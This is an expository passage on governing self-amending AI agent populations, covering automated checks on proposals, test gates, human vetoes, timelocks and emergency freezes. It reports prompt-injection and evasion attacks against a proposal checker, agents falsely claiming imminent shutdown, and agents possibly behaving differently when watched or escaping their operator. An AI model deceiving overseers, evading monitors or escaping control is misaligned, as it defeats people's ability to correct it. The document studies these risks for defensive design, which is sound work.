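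Some voting websites show a preview of a proposal's effects, but the proposer supplies it. Cai and colleagues instead simulate the proposal independently, from public records, and have a language model compare the result with the description. How many mismatches the model catches depends heavily on how its task is worded. When they asked GPT-4o whether a proposal did anything harmful or hidden that the description left out, it caught 47% of the mismatches in a test set of 144 proposals. When it had to find a sentence in the description to justify each action, it caught 83%. The same change raised the rate for Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, from 35% to 86%.

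The full system also requires the description of a risky action, such as a transfer of money, to give a specific amount, address or operation. On 3,864 proposals it caught 98% of the mismatches, and about 82% of its warnings were correct. This method would suit agent populations well, because a voter could do the same exercise before voting by listing the sentence that discloses each effect.

An independent check of this kind has become much cheaper. In 2023 Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune that auditing every proposal was necessary but slow, expensive and not yet normal practice. The automated check takes about nine seconds and costs eight cents. People still have to review its warnings. The large scan produced 671 warnings, of which 69 led to a malicious proposal, so a reviewer would read about ten for each attack.

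The check can also fail in several ways:

- **Deliberate evasion.** An attacker who knew the system's exact instructions could rewrite a description to get past both the system and a simulated voter about 30% of the time.
- **Instructions hidden in the description.** These changed the verdict in up to 60% of cases, until Cai and colleagues marked the description as untrusted text, which cut the rate to 4%. Agents that read proposals before voting need the same protection.
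- **Conditional effects.** The simulation records what the code does on one run. If a harmful part waits for a condition that does not hold yet, the record will omit it, as the fishery's dry run did.
- **Honest harm.** A clearly described law that takes one member's funds would pass, because the check looks only for undisclosed effects.

Specialist audits also have gaps. Feichtinger and colleagues found that they focus on faults in code, while many real attacks exploited people's habits or the market for votes. Voting websites can also have faults. For almost four months in 2021, the website Tally mistakenly recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. There is no sign that this changed a result, but voters should be able to see how the system recorded their vote.

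### Standard summaries

A standard ballot would make it harder for a proposer to choose which effects to mention. A program could fill in most of it from the simulation, including who gains or loses, when, under what conditions, and which existing rules change. A model, preferably not the one that drafted the law, would then need to write only a short explanation. Opponents could have equal space to reply.

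The replay suggests keeping a summary even when voters can read the code, because voters with only the code rejected many harmless laws. But no summary is neutral, since "1 agent removed" and "you will be removed" can both be true and yet produced very different votes. Whoever designs the form chooses between such wordings, so the form should be one of the rules that are hard to change. The operator should also test the form by showing agents the same proposals in two formats and comparing their votes.

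### Bundled changes

A proposer can also get an unpopular change passed by attaching it to something else. Suppose three firms have one vote each, and firms A and B each want a change that would benefit their own firm and harm the other two.

| Proposal | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's change | +5 | −4 | −4 | Fails 1–2 |
| B's change | −4 | +5 | −4 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 | −8 | Passes 2–1 |

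The bundle passes although it leaves the three firms worse off by six in total. Limiting each proposal to one subject would force separate votes, and both changes would fail unless A and B traded votes. Trading votes is riskier for them than bundling, because whichever firm gets its change first can break the deal. Two agents with the same principal wouldn't have that problem.

The same limit can block good bundles. If each −4 in the table were −2, both changes would still fail separately, but together they would leave the firms better off by two. Some changes also depend on each other. Agents who share a fishery might accept a strict catch limit only alongside payments to those who cannot live on it. If the catch limit passes and the payments fail, the group gets a law that hardly anyone wanted on its own.

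A more flexible rule would allow bundles but require a separate vote on any part that removes a member, takes property or changes the voting rules. If such a part failed, the proposer could withdraw the rest. In the fishery, the rule would have required a separate vote on each expulsion that agents had attached to a catch limit.

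## Testing a rule change and undoing it

Voters are guessing how a rule will work, even when they have an honest description of it. A population can test the guess by adopting a change provisionally, measuring its effects, and then keeping or undoing it. Hwang and colleagues studied self-revising teams that do something similar within a framework called AGORA (unrelated to Agora Nomic).

### How AGORA teams change themselves

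Each team has a chair, which receives the task, calls on the other agents and submits the answer. After a batch of up to 20 tasks, the agents update their own skills or memories and, in most versions, write notes about their teammates. Then they propose changes to the team. They can add roles, remove any role except the chair, and rewrite the constitution and the agents' prompts and settings. At most two role changes and two sets of edits go forward at a time. Without that limit, some teams grew from six roles to as many as 17.

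Hwang and colleagues compared four ways of deciding on proposals:

| Structure | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every agent | Nobody, since every proposal goes forward |
| Collaboration | Every agent | Teammates, who drop a proposal if more oppose it than support it |
| Conformity | The chair | The chair alone |
| Competition | The chair | The chair, after reading teammates' reviews |

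Under competition, the agent with the highest individual score also becomes chair for the next batch.

Before they apply to real work, the surviving proposals must pass a held-out gate, a test on tasks set aside for the purpose. The current team and a revised copy each attempt the same 20 problems, and the program discards all the changes if the copy does clearly worse. If fewer than ten test runs finish without crashing, the old rules stay. By contrast, at the step before the gate, the program keeps every proposal if it can't read the chair's decision.

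The experiments covered 27 combinations of team, learning method and type of task. Teams with no structure rarely gained much from changing themselves. They improved by at most 4.3 percentage points in 23 combinations, including 11 in which they got worse. The best of the other three structures beat "none" in 24 combinations, but if all four were equally good, the best of three would still beat the fourth in about 20. Only seven of the differences were statistically significant, and each team went through the process only once.

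The largest gain over a strong agent working alone came on web research questions. In this team, a strong model searched the web and weaker models filled the other roles, including chair. The team answered 48% of the questions correctly before any changes. The web agent then became chair through competition and did most of the work itself, and the score rose to 74%. The same strong model reached 49% when it learned without a team.

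Hwang and colleagues conclude that good structures move authority to the most capable member. That happened in some of their best teams, but competition did not do it reliably. In teams that mixed the two models, only two of the seven changes of chair promoted an agent running on the stronger one. Some promotions also rested on very little evidence. One agent became chair after succeeding on its only task, ahead of a rival that had succeeded on 15 of 20. The program changes the chair after the gate, so a new chair never has to pass the test.

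### What 20 problems can show

Suppose the current team solves 10 of the 20 problems. The gate treats 50% as that team's true success rate and calculates the probability that a team with this rate would score as low as the revised team or lower. It rejects the changes if that probability is 30% or less, which here means the revised team solved 8 or fewer problems.

| True success rate after the change | Chance that the gate rejects it |
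|---|---|
| 50% (harmless) | 25% |
| 45% | 41% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 89% |

The gate therefore rejects a quarter of harmless changes and still accepts 40% of those that lower the team's success rate by ten points. Hwang and colleagues chose a lenient test because rerunning an unchanged team alters the outcome of about a third of the problems. At the conventional 5% level, the gate would reject only scores of 5 or lower and would detect a fall to 40% only 13% of the time.

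The 25% is slightly too low because the current team's score of 10 out of 20 is also noisy. If a third of outcomes change at random between runs, an unchanged team scores at least two lower on its second run about 28% of the time.

A gate can also require evidence that a change is an improvement. One of AGORA's learning methods does this for an agent's individual skills. If the old skill solved 10 problems, the new one has to solve at least 12. This rule rejects 40% of the skills that would raise the true success rate to 60%. It suits changes that could do serious damage, but AGORA's more permissive team gate is better for changes that are easy to reverse.

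A harmful change bundled with others can pass a gate, just as it can pass a vote. In *MAC* (2026), a system in which agents write and revise a constitution, the editor revises one rule at a time so that each edit can be compared and audited. The system also keeps a history of rejected edits to avoid repeating them. Testing four changes separately in AGORA would take 100 runs instead of 40, and would still miss harm that appears only when two of them are in force together.

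### Small losses that add up

AGORA's gate compares each revised team with the team just before it. If every proposal lowers the solve rate by five percentage points, about 58% of proposals will pass. After seven proposals, about four will have taken effect, and a team that started with a solve rate of 50% will be down to about 30%. The gate would have an 89% chance of rejecting a single change that caused the same 20-point drop.

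Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. A trial may accept a new drug if it is "not much worse" than the current one, and the next trial uses the new drug as its standard. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments, each slightly worse than the last, and the fourth is 40% less effective than the original. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted loss of effectiveness partly on the older drug's original results against a placebo.

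An agent population can do the same by also comparing each new version with the original team. Suppose four changes each lower the team's score by five points, and each team used for comparison scores exactly its average. All four changes pass AGORA's gate 12% of the time, but they pass a comparison with the original team only 0.6% of the time. Running the original again adds 20 runs to each test. The comparison with the current team is still necessary because, without it, a team that had improved to 70% could slide back to 50% and still pass.

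Larger tests take much longer. To catch 80% of five-point losses while rejecting only 5% of harmless changes, the gate needs about 820 problems, or 1,640 runs, if a third of outcomes still vary between runs. At AGORA's limits of 15 minutes per run and six runs at once, that could take nearly three days, compared with less than two hours for the present gate. Catching ten-point losses takes about 205 problems, but AGORA's whole collection of web questions has only 77.

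### Stopping early and rationing errors

A test can save runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough, but an operator who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually see a lucky streak. One remedy is to keep a score that starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version solves a problem, and halves whenever only the old version does. If the change doesn't help, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator looks. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough to reach 20.

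Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply tests of this kind to AI systems that modify themselves. They also ration errors across the whole series of changes. One of their schedules gives the *k*th test an error rate of

0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1))

so the rates never add up to more than 5%. The first test gets 2.5% and the tenth 0.045%, which means that the tenth change needs evidence of 2,200 instead of 20. Useful changes then become hard to adopt. In one of their calculations, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at a constant 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the tenth test's level. Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar shrinking budget, and also requires more evidence when a change alters the conditions in which the system judges it.

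This caution may improve the final result only a little. On one numerical task, Wu and colleagues found that a quick check alone let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while full confirmation let in none across 2,000 runs. Full confirmation raised final success from 75.8% to 77.7% but required about nine times as many comparisons.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found the same pattern in single agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflow. They tested a "greedy" gate, which kept any change with a higher validation score, and 46% of the changes it accepted did not help. Their own gate, TRUST, cut this to 3%. Average final gains were similar, at 23.6 points for the greedy gate and 24.8 for TRUST. The gates differed more in the worst decline along the way, which averaged 5 points for the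 greedy gate and 0.05 for TRUST. A strict gate is therefore most useful where even a temporary decline would hurt someone. A gate can also be too strict, since one of those they compared never accepted a change.

TRUST's guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep, because in these experiments it allowed any loss smaller than ten points. Another weakness is that changes gradually come to fit the test problems when a gate reuses them. Gao and colleagues correct for this by having TRUST require more evidence from examples it has probably used before. AGORA makes no such correction, although it uses the same 20 problems every time.

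### What a task score leaves out

Suppose the warehouse agents adopt a rule that makes lorries wait in a residential street until a bay is free. Bookings run more smoothly and the score rises, because it doesn't account for the neighbours' lost sleep. An operator has to decide in advance which outsiders to ask and what to measure, and set a separate limit for each measurement so that faster loading can't offset harm to the neighbours.

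Rare accidents are also easy to miss. If a rule causes a serious accident once in a thousand tasks, 20 test problems will reveal it about 2% of the time. Ruling out an accident rate that high takes about 3,000 runs without an accident.

A score can also rise because power has become concentrated. The first chair of AGORA's web research team had no search tools, partly to stop it from doing everything itself, and it needed a separate agent to check the format of each answer. The web agent that replaced it could search, and usually worked alone. This improved accuracy on the test questions, but it left one agent to find the facts, judge them and submit the answer. A rule that took away one firm's votes might not affect the score, so changes to voting rights need review however well the team performs.

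A rule that scores well may still fail under conditions the test didn't include. The evolved constitution for the public goods game, for example, did well until the incentives changed.

### Trying a rule on real work

Some effects of a rule appear only when it governs real work. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, and it means the rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, must win the next vote. In the warehouse, passing or repealing an ordinary rule takes seven of the twelve votes. If support for a permanent rule falls to six, the six opponents can't repeal it. If the rule has an expiry date, they can end it by refusing to renew it, because renewal also takes seven votes.

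Automatic expiry suits experimental rules better than protective ones. A limit on flammable liquids shouldn't lapse because the agents forgot to vote on renewing it. A renewal vote is also a weak check if the agents approve nearly everything, as the Claude town did, so the ballot should show the trial's results beside the proposer's predictions.

With staged introduction, a rule applies to a small part of the work first. If a new penalty for overstaying covers one bay out of ten, it affects only about a tenth of bookings if it turns out to be a bad idea. But the operator has to wait ten times as long to observe the same number of bookings under the new rule. Agents may also move their bookings to the other nine bays, which would make the trial bay look efficient, but this effect would disappear if the rule covered all ten. Some rules, such as the threshold for passing a vote, can't be staged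 because a single vote can't have two thresholds.

The Tezos blockchain once included a trial in its amendment procedure. During a "Testing" period, its servers automatically started a separate test chain running the proposed software. Tezos' *Protocol Florence* explains that the Florence upgrade removed the test chain because it was complex and nobody used it. The upgrade took effect in May 2021.

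The period still exists, now called "Cooldown", between a vote on whether to consider a proposal and the final vote. Tezos' *Governance and self-amendment* describes it as time for the community to keep testing and prepare its equipment. Nomadic Labs said in *Florence our next protocol upgrade proposal* that it would continue to use test chains outside the voting process. Tezos' *History of amendments* reports that such testing exposed undocumented breaking changes in a version of Florence with an extra feature. The procedure now guarantees time for testing, but it does not ensure that anyone will run a test.

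### What a restored text leaves behind

Once a new rule has governed real work, restoring the old one may not undo the new rule's effects. Wu and colleagues point out that a system can often return to a saved version without recovering the resources it spent or the opportunities it missed.

| What the rule did | What remains after reversal | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out funds | The recipient has the money | Hold payments until the trial ends |
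| Deleted an agent | A restored copy lacks anything learned since its last backup | Suspend the agent instead |
| Changed memories | Agents act on what they learned under the rule | Label memories with the rules then in force |
| Removed voters | Rules passed without them still stand | Repeat those votes |

Memories are the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a trial rule requires one agent to ignore requests from another firm, and its teammates note that it is uncooperative. They may keep avoiding that agent after the rule is removed. AGORA's gate covers the team's shared rules but not the notes agents keep about one another.

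Removing voters can also affect decisions on unrelated subjects. If a trial rule expels three of the warehouse's twelve agents, a simple majority falls from seven votes to five. Five agents might then pass a new booking rule that stays in force after the three return, even though five votes would not have been enough with all twelve agents in the population.

The power to revert a change has to lie outside the rules on trial, or a bad rule could prevent its own reversal. For example, an amendment might let the chair choose the test problems, or declare that a trial ends only when the chair accepts the results. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no candidate change can rewrite. A change to that layer needs a separate justification, because passing the old test is no evidence that the new test is sound. Tezos lacks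 this separation. Its amendment rules can themselves be amended, as Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process* notes, so an ordinary upgrade could abolish the test chain.

Whoever controls the reversal can abuse it by undoing any change they dislike. Letting them restore only the last accepted version, and only under conditions that everyone knew before the trial began, is safer. They also need a complete copy of that version, including memories, balances and the electoral roll, stored where the agents can't edit it. The operator should practise restoring it before the trial, when a missing file is still easy to replace.

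## Delays, human vetoes and emergency powers

A human can intervene before or after an amendment takes effect. Under *prior approval*, a change waits until a human signs it. Under a *veto with a time limit*, it takes effect at the deadline unless a human objects. Under *later repeal*, it takes effect at once, and a human may undo it. All three would give much the same result if the reviewer read every proposal immediately, but they differ when the reviewer is unavailable or behind.

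| Form | If the human is silent | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The old rule stays | Useful repairs sit in a queue |
| Veto with a time limit | The new rule starts at the deadline | A harmful rule passes unread |
| Later repeal | The new rule stays in force | The harm comes before anyone looks |

Suppose a change is harmful with probability *p*. It does harm *H* if it is, and brings a benefit *B* if it isn't. When nobody reads it, prior approval forgoes an expected (1 − *p*)*B* and a veto lets through an expected *pH*. Prior approval is therefore the better default when

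*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

When *p* = 5% and *B* = 10, a new booking penalty that could do 20 units of harm makes the two sides 1 and 9.5, so the penalty can pass by default. If expelling a member could do 1,000 units of harm, the two sides are 50 and 9.5, so the expulsion should wait for a signature.

The formula leaves out how often the reviewer is silent, because that rate multiplies both sides equally. This no longer holds if an agent exploits the silence, for example by submitting a bad rule on the evening before a public holiday. The proposals nobody reads will then be worse than average.

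### How much a person can read

The ten Claude agents in *Emergence World* made 58 proposals in 15 days. If each proposal takes 15 minutes to review, one person could handle them in about an hour a day. A thousand agents proposing at the same rate would make about 387 proposals a day, which would take 97 hours to review. A person reviewing for six hours a day could handle 24 proposals, so the operator would need about 16 reviewers working every day.

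The extrapolation is rough. Agents in a larger population might find that someone had already proposed their idea. The Gemini town's rate would give 43 hours instead of 97. On the other hand, the agents had to walk to a town hall to propose anything, a constraint most working populations won't have. Averages also hide busy days, such as the first, when the Claude agents passed twelve measures that would take three hours to read.

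With a single reviewer for the thousand agents, 363 proposals a day go unread. If proposals need prior approval, nearly 11,000 are waiting after a month, and if the reviewer has only a veto, all the unread proposals become rules. The only solution is to choose carefully which 6% or so of the proposals the reviewer sees.

By the inequality above, a human should approve a change in advance if the harm would fall on people without a vote, if nobody could reverse it, or if it alters who votes, how votes count or who can stop a change. In the warehouse, this applies to changes to the storage limit, each firm's votes and the amendment clause, and to removals from the list of flammable liquids. Requiring ten votes out of twelve protects the third firm's votes only as long as three of its four agents refuse to vote for the change. Rehm's agents could be persuaded to vote for their own removal, so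 the firm's manager should have to sign as well.

Changes to booking times and small penalties can take effect after a delay during which a manager may object. A program can sort the changes, since every rule already belongs to a tier.

The operator also needs to screen proposals, because some harmful ones will look routine. Suppose 1% of the 387 daily proposals are harmful, and an automated check flags 90% of those along with 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 23 proposals a day to read, which is just manageable. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the harmful ones, the two checks together stop 72%, and about one harmful rule a day gets through. That is tolerable only if every change that can pass by default is easy to undo.

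### How well people review

An 80% rejection rate may be optimistic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise helped, but wrong suggestions still reduced their accuracy by nearly half. A reviewer who sees "approved by nine agents out of ten" above a proposal is in a similar position.

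Volume makes this worse. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial and the doctors were right to dismiss them, but dismissing alerts all day becomes a habit.

People seem to approve most requests from AI agents too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't show that the users were careless. Operators need to know how often people approve bad requests, which an overall approval rate doesn't measure. They could find out by occasionally planting a harmful proposal for human reviewers, as suggested earlier for testing agents.

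Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This gives some support to vetoes over prior approval where mistakes do little harm, although a programmer watching one agent's work has a much easier job than someone watching a thousand agents change their own rules.

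In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the appearance of oversight then helps to justify faulty systems. Before an agency relies on human reviewers, it should have to show that they catch errors. It is reasonable to ask the same of an operator who proposes to put a human in the loop.

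### The case against constant review

Akkil and colleagues object that continuous review gives up the autonomy the agents were built for, and that nobody could do it for a large population. They list three alternatives: software gates that make forbidden actions impossible, automated reviewers, and self-government by the agents. They call all three plausible but untested over long periods.

This is hard to dispute as an argument about individual actions. In the mixed town, the two agents running on Claude took 8,168 actions between them in 15 days. Ten agents that active would take about 700 actions for every amendment the Claude town proposed. The best reply is that an operator can stop reviewing actions and still review changes to the rules, which are far rarer and each govern many later actions.

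Speed also matters less for amendments than for routine actions. A heating agent is useless if it must wait a day for permission to open a valve, but delaying a change to a comfort band from Monday to Tuesday does little harm.

The alternatives still need a person too. A gate enforces the rule it is given, so someone has to decide who may change the gate. Automated review can miss unauthorised actions. Anthropic's classifier, built to replace many of Claude Code's permission requests, missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. In the town that practised self-government most, nearly everything was approved.

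Akkil and colleagues found that the five towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and that their eventual outcomes were largely settled by then. If that holds more widely, an operator with limited time for review should review heavily at the start and check only a sample later. But the finding rests on one reported run per town, and a population that behaves well for a week may have learned to tell when people are watching.

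### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. Article 14 requires human confirmation of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

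High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Agents that book loading bays are probably outside the list, but would probably fall within it if they voted to start allocating shifts to warehouse staff according to each worker's past behaviour. An amendment can bring a whole population under the Act, so a person should look at any amendment that extends what the agents decide about people.

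A "substantial modification" to a system already covered requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This exception might cover an amendment clause with fixed limits, but it is much less likely to cover an open-ended one.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Operators should confirm which date is in force for their kind of system.

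### Compound's seven days

A timelock holds an approved change for a fixed period so that there is time to veto it. The lending service Compound planned a minimum of two days. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the contract, described this as moving from "instant, forced" upgrades to "time-delayed, opt-out" ones. Users who disliked a change could withdraw their money before it took effect.

In September 2021, Compound's members voted 729,781 to nil for Proposal 62, which changed how the service distributed rewards in its own token, COMP. It took effect on 29 September with a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. The repair was delayed because it had to go through the normal procedure, which BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug* breaks down as two days of review, three of voting and two of timelock. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi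 Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that Compound had designed this process to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

Within hours of the discovery, one member proposed switching the rewards off. The proposal passed, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because other services claimed COMP automatically and their users' transactions would have failed. A narrower patch took effect on 8 October, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). In the meantime, more COMP had flowed from a reserve into the faulty contract. Tally, which hosts such votes online, reported that the amount at risk grew from 280,000 tokens to about 480,000. Users returned 163,000 and left about 130,000 unclaimed. Roughly 200,000, worth some $60 million, were still missing in mid-October.

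The timelock accounted for only two of the seven days. A more serious problem is that the faulty upgrade had been through the same procedure. Several members had vetted it and nobody noticed the bug, so a delay helps only if reviewers use it to look for faults.

An extra day of delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from attacks than it causes by postponing urgent repairs. Suppose that two of every 100 amendments are attacks that would each cause 500 units of harm, and an extra day raises the chance of catching each one from 60% to 70%. The extra day then prevents an expected 2 × 0.1 × 500 = 100 units of harm. If three of the 100 are urgent repairs, and each causes 50 units of harm for every day it waits, the extra day also adds 3 × 50 = 150 units. In that case the delay should be shorter, unless urgent repairs have a faster route.

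Tally suggested a fast track with a shorter delay and a higher threshold. Beanstalk had almost the same arrangement, and its attacker used it. A fast track that can only stop things is safer, because someone who captures it can do less damage. But Compound's cancelled proposal shows that stopping can also break things. The operator should design the pause beforehand, test it, and warn everyone who depends on the system. In Ghoroghi's building, a refused command leaves the equipment on a standing schedule that the verifier keeps certified as safe.

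Delays for agents also need to be counted in the working hours of the people who can object. A 24-hour timelock that starts at six on a Friday evening ends on Saturday, before the warehouse managers return to work. A delay of eight working hours, though nominally shorter, would give them a full day to object.

### A council that can act within hours

Amending the constitution of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, takes about 49 days. Goverland (2026) lists the steps: a week of discussion, a week for a trial vote, three days' notice, 14 days of voting, and at least 18 days before the change takes effect. In contrast, nine of the Security Council's twelve members can skip all these steps and replace the network's core contracts immediately.

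In April 2026 the council used this power to freeze 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, after a theft from the project Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put the whole theft at $292 million. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's notice to members, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council altered a contract so that it could issue a transaction as if it were the thief, moved the money to an address nobody controls, and restored the original contract, all in one step.

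Members mostly approved. Several also pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate anyone, and that there was no published rule for when it was allowed to. They asked for criteria, limits and a report after each use.

The council's latest freeze, on 29 October 2026, followed the theft from the exchange Binance and covered 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own voting token. Only a members' vote can release the funds. Binance asked for one on 5 November, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million votes in favour by 2 December, above the quorum of 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 days.

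Nine people can freeze money in hours, but unfreezing it takes seven weeks, which is sensible for stolen funds. The freeze has no expiry date, so it lasts indefinitely if the members never vote. Automatic expiry would be worse here, because the thief would get the money back. Expiry is the better default for a suspended agent or rule, where nobody has proved anything yet.

The frozen ARB amount to half of the minimum quorum, so the freeze also kept a large block of votes from a thief. An emergency body that can move anybody's tokens could use the same power to take votes from an honest opponent, changing the electorate whatever the constitution says about who may vote.

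Another *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes a flaw in Arbitrum's timelock that would have let anyone cut the link through which approved constitutional changes arrive. Members could still have voted, but none of those changes would have taken effect. Any such attack had to wait in a seven-day queue, which gave the council time to fix the flaw in May, about 66 hours after hearing of it. A delay protects a system when it is longer than the time needed to notice a problem, gather the people who can act, and act. An operator can measure that time with a drill.

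### Leaving as a form of veto

People who can't stop a change may still be able to leave before it reaches them. Lido, a service that pools ether to earn rewards, turned this into a formal check in 2025. Holders of one token, LDO, vote on Lido's rules. The people whose ether is at stake hold a different token, stETH, which carries no vote. Under *dual governance* they can lock their stETH in protest. Once the locked share *R* reaches 1% of the supply, approved changes have to wait

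5 + 40 × (*R* − 1%)/(10% − 1%) days

| Share of stETH locked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
| 4% | 18 days |
| 7% | 32 days |
| 10% | 45 days, then exit |

If at least 10% is still locked when the 45 days are up, a "rage quit" begins. No change can take effect until everyone who locked tokens has been able to withdraw their ether.

The delay grows with the size of the protest, so a small group can gain time to warn others but can't block a change outright. The people who would bear the loss hold this check, and Ghoroghi's tenants could hold a similar one over their building's agents. It depends on objectors paying attention, and reaching 10% of stETH would require them to coordinate a great deal of money.

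Members of Steem had no such mechanism when Justin Sun's side took over its block producers, so they created their own way to leave. On 20 March 2020 they launched Hive, a copy of the blockchain with everyone's balances except, chiefly, the coins Sun had acquired with the company, which had won the votes on Steem. However, two months later Steem's new leadership seized about 23.6 million coins from 64 accounts, including those of prominent Hive supporters who still had money on the old chain.

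A group of agents could copy its rules and memories in seconds, but it couldn't copy a shared resource such as a loading bay. Leaving is therefore a weaker threat when the value lies in something the members share than when it lies in the members themselves. The right to leave should belong to the principals, because a population that moves itself to other servers when it dislikes a decision has escaped its operator. Under this rule, a firm could withdraw its four agents, but they couldn't withdraw themselves.

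### When the veto holder is the problem

A sole veto holder may take bribes, fall ill or work for one side. Giving the veto to a panel makes bribery harder but absences more disruptive. If a panel of *n* needs *k* signatures to act, an attacker must win over *k* members to use its powers and *n* − *k* + 1 to stop it from acting.

| Panel | To control it | To paralyse it | Can act if each member is reachable 90% of the time | 70% of the time |
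|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 | 97% | 49% |

The last two columns assume that members are absent independently. This assumption fails if they all live in the same time zone, because most of them will be asleep at four in the morning.

Ruan and Zhang give AgentCity's panel of human judges several safeguards. No judge may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same kind in a row. Judges with a link to an agent in the case must stand aside. Removing a judge takes two-thirds of the panel, or five out of seven. This threshold is a weak point because three corrupt judges can protect one another from removal. The panel also holds too much power, since it freezes agents, punishes their owners and amends the constitution. If a separate body held the power to amend, whoever captured the panel could halt the economy but not rewrite its rules.

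Conflicts between principals are harder to prevent by design. If each warehouse manager can veto anything, each can also demand a favour in return for not using the veto. If two managers can override the third, the veto won't protect a firm that the other two want to exploit. A workable compromise is to let each manager veto only changes to their own firm's votes, property or staff, and changes to safety rules.

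Outsiders can also enter the dispute. After Arbitrum's April freeze, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, wrote to its members on behalf of people with court judgments against North Korea and served them with a restraining notice over the ether. The Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* reported that the court later allowed a vote to move the money to a company, Aave LLC, where the restraint would still apply. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that in the Binance case, Binance's companies offered the council's members unlimited cover against legal claims. Without such protection, members might be too frightened of lawsuits to act, but it would be better if it came from the whole membership rather than from the party asking for the money.

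A mistaken veto is also hard to detect. Ghoroghi notes that when a verifier wrongly permits a command, the building gets too hot and the meters show it, but a refused command never runs, so there is nothing to measure. Reviewers are therefore blamed for mistaken approvals but almost never for mistaken vetoes, which will push them towards refusing. A partial remedy is to simulate a sample of vetoed amendments under the conditions that actually followed.

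Emergencies can also be extended indefinitely. The Roman Republic limited dictators to six months, and that limit lasted for centuries before Caesar took the office for life. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that each renewal should need a larger majority of the legislature, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. These thresholds would do little to prevent renewals in a population like the Claude town, whose agents cast 98% of their votes in favour. For agents, emergency powers should lapse on a fixed date unless the principals renew them, and whoever declares the emergency shouldn't gain power from it.

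### Automatic freezes

A program can still stop a task if nobody answers. AgentCity's Guardian module compares each agent's behaviour with that agent's past behaviour. Two separate scorers measure the deviation, and an anomaly freezes the task until the judges look at it.

Monitoring that flags deviations from past behaviour could misfire badly after an amendment. If the agents vote to change how they work, they will all start to deviate on the same day, for legitimate reasons. The baseline has to be reset whenever a rule changes, and that would be a convenient time for someone to hide misconduct.

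In *Emergence World*, Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked each flag against the records. In the mixed town, they could confirm only 12 of 28 flags. Some of the false alarms concerned agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, so a system that automatically froze every flagged agent would have frozen these witnesses too.

The agents' own alarms were also unreliable. The Claude town had no thefts or assaults, but in 18 confirmed cases an agent told others that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down when the ledger showed that it still had some. If agents could trigger an emergency power by announcing an emergency, it would often be triggered by false alarms. The trigger should be something a program can check directly, such as a balance, a temperature or a missed signal from the operator.

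Halting amendments is nearly always safe because the agents can keep working under the last rules a human accepted, whereas halting the agents themselves may be dangerous if they run a heating system or a hospital's supplies. Freezing amendments is therefore a good response to an absent reviewer. For example, if no manager has logged in for a week, every proposal waits instead of passing by default.

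### Keeping the veto out of the agents' reach

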